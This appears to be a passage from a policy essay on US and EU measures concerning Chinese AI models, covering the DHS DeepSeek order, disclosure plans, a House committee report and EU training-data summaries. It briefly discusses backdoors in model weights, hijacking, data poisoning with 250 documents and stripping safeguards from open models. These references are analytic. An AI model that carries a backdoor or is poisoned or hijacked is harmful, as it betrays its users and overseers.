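The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead named one company. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes an official notice of 20 October announcing an order dated 24 July. Civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they already have, but they can ask for exceptions.

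Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* explains the procedure, which Congress created in 2018. A council of federal officials recommends excluding a product, and DHS, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can each issue an order for the systems they oversee. The DHS order therefore leaves out national security systems. The first order, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company, so the government does not use this power only against companies from adversary countries. Contractors must check for new orders at least every three months.

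*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that DHS gave three reasons for the ban: DeepSeek sends data to servers in China, its products could contain malware, and they endanger federal computer systems generally. The first is a very good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app and website, because no test of the model can show what the Chinese authorities will order the company to hand over. A less restrictive rule would probably not work as well.

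The first reason doesn't apply when an agency runs a copy of DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. The model could still contain a backdoor, and CAISI found that attackers could hijack DeepSeek's 2025 models much more easily than leading American ones. But the agency could test for hijacking and keep the model away from sensitive systems. The case for a complete ban is weaker in this situation, and it depends on how many backdoors the tests would miss.

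The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An obvious reading covers products that run DeepSeek's weights or a version retrained by another company. A wider reading would include models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and the widest would include anything that uses a design or code DeepSeek published. Moonshot adapted the design of its K2 models from DeepSeek's V3, so on the widest reading the order could cover Composer 2, even though its weights began with Moonshot. Cisco's definition of descent doesn't count a shared design, and a safety rule probably shouldn't either, because a backdoor in one model's weights doesn't pass to another model that shares only its design.

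An agency can find DeepSeek's own app by its name. To find an adapted copy of DeepSeek's model inside another company's scheduling software, the agency must either rely on the seller to disclose it or use fingerprinting. Fingerprinting would work well for products that contain DeepSeek's weights, but it couldn't show which published code a programmer had borrowed.

The order looks more like security policy than an attempt to protect American AI companies, because it benefits all of DeepSeek's rivals, including Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. An agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen. But this also makes the order inconsistent, since Chinese law applies to Alibaba too. DHS could reply that it acted where it had evidence about a particular company, which is better than judging every company in a country alike.

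John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wants to go further. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he praised the order and promoted the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal systems from using AI models from any foreign adversary. Congress had not passed the bill when the order became public. The bill would end the inconsistent treatment of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it would also treat a model with good test results like one with bad results.

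### Naming companies that use Chinese models

The two measures so far concern the government's own computers. In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring private companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

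Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese AI without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. That is a different aim from informing customers, for which a notice would include which model a company uses and where it runs. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. A company that sent its customers' messages to Alibaba's servers in China might post the same notice as Airbnb, although only that company would be exposing data to the Chinese authorities. The American meat labels had a similar fault.

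Companies might also disagree about what counts as using a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters could argue that its retrained version of Qwen is no longer Chinese. A bank whose programmers use Composer 2 may not think it uses Kimi. A company that chose an Nvidia Nemotron model for being American might have to post a notice if that model began as Qwen.

Nobody has explained how officials would check the notices. If disclosing that it used a Chinese model cost a company $2 million in business, and officials caught one in ten companies that hid it, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to make honesty worthwhile. With a smaller fine, the notices would mostly embarrass companies that told the truth.

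A rule requiring companies to name the exact release of every model they use, American or Chinese, would give customers more information than a rule covering only Chinese models, without treating foreign developers worse. But it might not discourage the use of Chinese models as much, so whether officials would accept it as a substitute depends on whether they want to inform customers or discourage that use. The developers of American open-weight models, including Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, would gain most from the narrower rule because their products compete with Qwen for the same customers.

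The measures draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable models in very different places. The table shows how five models would fare.

| Model | March draft | June draft's preferred group | DeepSeek order | Disclosure plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Allowed if it has no foreign components | Included | Not covered | No notice |
| A French company's model | Banned | Left out | Not covered | No notice |
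| Cursor's Composer 2 | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Probably needs a notice |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Banned | Left out | Not covered | Needs a notice |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Banned | Left out | Banned | Needs a notice |

How a rule treats the French model is the best test of whether its purpose is security or protectionism. France is an American ally, and its government has little reason to order a backdoor in software for American agencies. French courts could demand data from a French company that hosted the model, but not if the agency hosted it. Favouring American models over a French model that the agency hosts is therefore industrial policy, even if the clause is labelled as security.

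### The committees' case for acting early

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their joint report on 20 November, after spending seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also consulted AI developers and received classified briefings. The Homeland Security Committee makes the best available argument for caring where a model comes from before anyone has found a defect in it.

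The argument starts with a 2012 warning from another House committee that telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The joint report predicts that the same will happen with AI, though a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. Replacing a model can take months.

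The report also gives evidence that China wants other countries to depend on its models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of exporting cheap technology that users find hard to stop using. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, and state funds support them. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

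Suppose replacing a Chinese model would cost a company $200,000 today, but $2 million in three years, after it has built more products on the model. Ignoring any savings from using a cheaper model in the meantime, the company should replace the Chinese model now if the chance of having to remove it later is above 10 per cent. Nobody knows that chance, but 10 per cent is not absurd, given what happened to Huawei. Replacing the model now could therefore make sense even without proof that any current model is dangerous.

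Good records would weaken the case for replacing the model now. If the company knew exactly where the model was running, it might be able to remove it later for $500,000. Replacing it now would then be worthwhile only if the chance of having to remove it later exceeded 40 per cent. The committees' recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" could improve safety even if Chinese models turned out to be harmless, because companies sometimes need to remove American models too.

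The comparison with Huawei is inexact because a manufacturer can alter network equipment through software updates, but a developer can't alter weights that a company has already downloaded. If Beijing cut off access to new versions of Qwen, an American company using it would gradually fall behind its competitors. That would harm the company, but not in the way that losing its telephone network overnight would.

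Some of the report's most alarming evidence doesn't support rules on origin. In September and October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Both are good reasons to worry about releasing such models, but the attacker could use DeepSeek whether or not the banks did.

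The committees also found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones at the price and performance the market demands, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". These recommendations are industrial policy with a security purpose. Subsidising an American open model would reduce dependence on China without forbidding anyone to use Qwen, so it would restrict trade less than a ban. Taxpayers would pay for the subsidy, whereas most of the cost of a ban would fall on companies that now save money by using Chinese models.

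### Objections from Beijing and from users

China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicizing trade and technology, which it said would hold back AI around the world. That is a fair criticism of rules that apply to a model regardless of its test results, but it is less convincing as an answer to concerns about who can compel a developer, because China's own intelligence law created much of that problem.

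American users mostly make a practical argument. Airbnb points to its American providers, and Thomson Reuters says its version of Qwen runs entirely on its own systems. These arrangements address the risk to customers' data. Moolenaar replies that risks remain even then. He is right, since running a model on American servers doesn't remove a backdoor. The users could strengthen their case by publishing safety tests of the exact versions they run and explaining what those models can do, because a model that drafts replies about a late check-in can do less harm than one that can issue refunds or change passwords.

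### Europe's summaries of training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of any nationality to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" for each general-purpose AI model they sell or release in the EU. The rule has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

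In the Commission's template, developers describe their main sources of data, name the large public datasets they used, and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. Developers also identify any existing model they started from and any models that generated synthetic training data. A European summary is therefore partly a lineage certificate, but the developer writes it and no third party confirms its contents.

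Companies that adapt somebody else's model may have to publish a summary too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company counts as the developer of a new model if its retraining used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the computing was divided in the same way, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then have to describe its own data and name Kimi K2.5 as the base, and Moonshot would be responsible for the rest. A company that made only small changes to Qwen would not have to publish a summary, which spares small firms a cost but leaves gaps in the record.

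The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and those groups gain most from them. They are much less useful for safety. A website with 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly be too small to appear in the top 10 per cent of domains. The Commission is supposed to check that a developer has published a proper summary, but not to go through the training data work by work. A developer could probably leave out a dataset without being noticed, unless a copyright owner recognised its work in the model's answers.

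The rule does well on the questions that trade judges ask. It applies to Mistral in Paris just as it does to OpenAI and Alibaba, and developers that release a model's weights for free must still comply. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. This is a small extra cost that European developers don't face, but regulators have a good reason to require it because they need someone they can reach. A Chinese developer might find it harder than a European one to publish its sources if Chinese law treated them as secret, but the European rule doesn't single out Chinese developers.

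### Europe's preference for European suppliers

The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 also promotes a "buy European" approach to AI, especially in the public sector and with an emphasis on open-source products. Six months earlier, the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended partly to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for buying its own cloud services, which shows how such a preference can work. Bidders had to reach minimum levels on eight measures of "sovereignty", and the Commission then combined their marks into a score.

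| Measure | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environment | 5% |

The measure for data and AI includes whether companies develop, train and host their models under EU control, so it works partly as a certificate of origin. A bidder with full marks for its supply chain and half marks for security would beat a bidder with the reverse by 5 points, if both met the minimum levels and were equal on everything else. That is reasonable if the Commission's main fear is losing access to its computers, but it would be a poor way to choose the system that is hardest to hack.

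European fears about depending on American suppliers have some basis. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal executive at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that Microsoft could not rule out giving French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent. A year later, two Claude models went offline because of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. European officials can therefore make much the same argument about American suppliers that American officials make about Chinese ones.

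The preference also benefits European companies that have struggled to compete with American cloud providers, and the Commission says it wants them to grow. Under the WTO's procurement agreement, excluding American bidders because of their nationality would be harder to defend than excluding Chinese ones. A narrower rule could require each bidder to show that the service would keep running and its data would stay private if a foreign government ordered the supplier to stop or to hand over records. An American developer might meet this requirement by giving a European operator a copy of its model's weights and a permanent right to run them.
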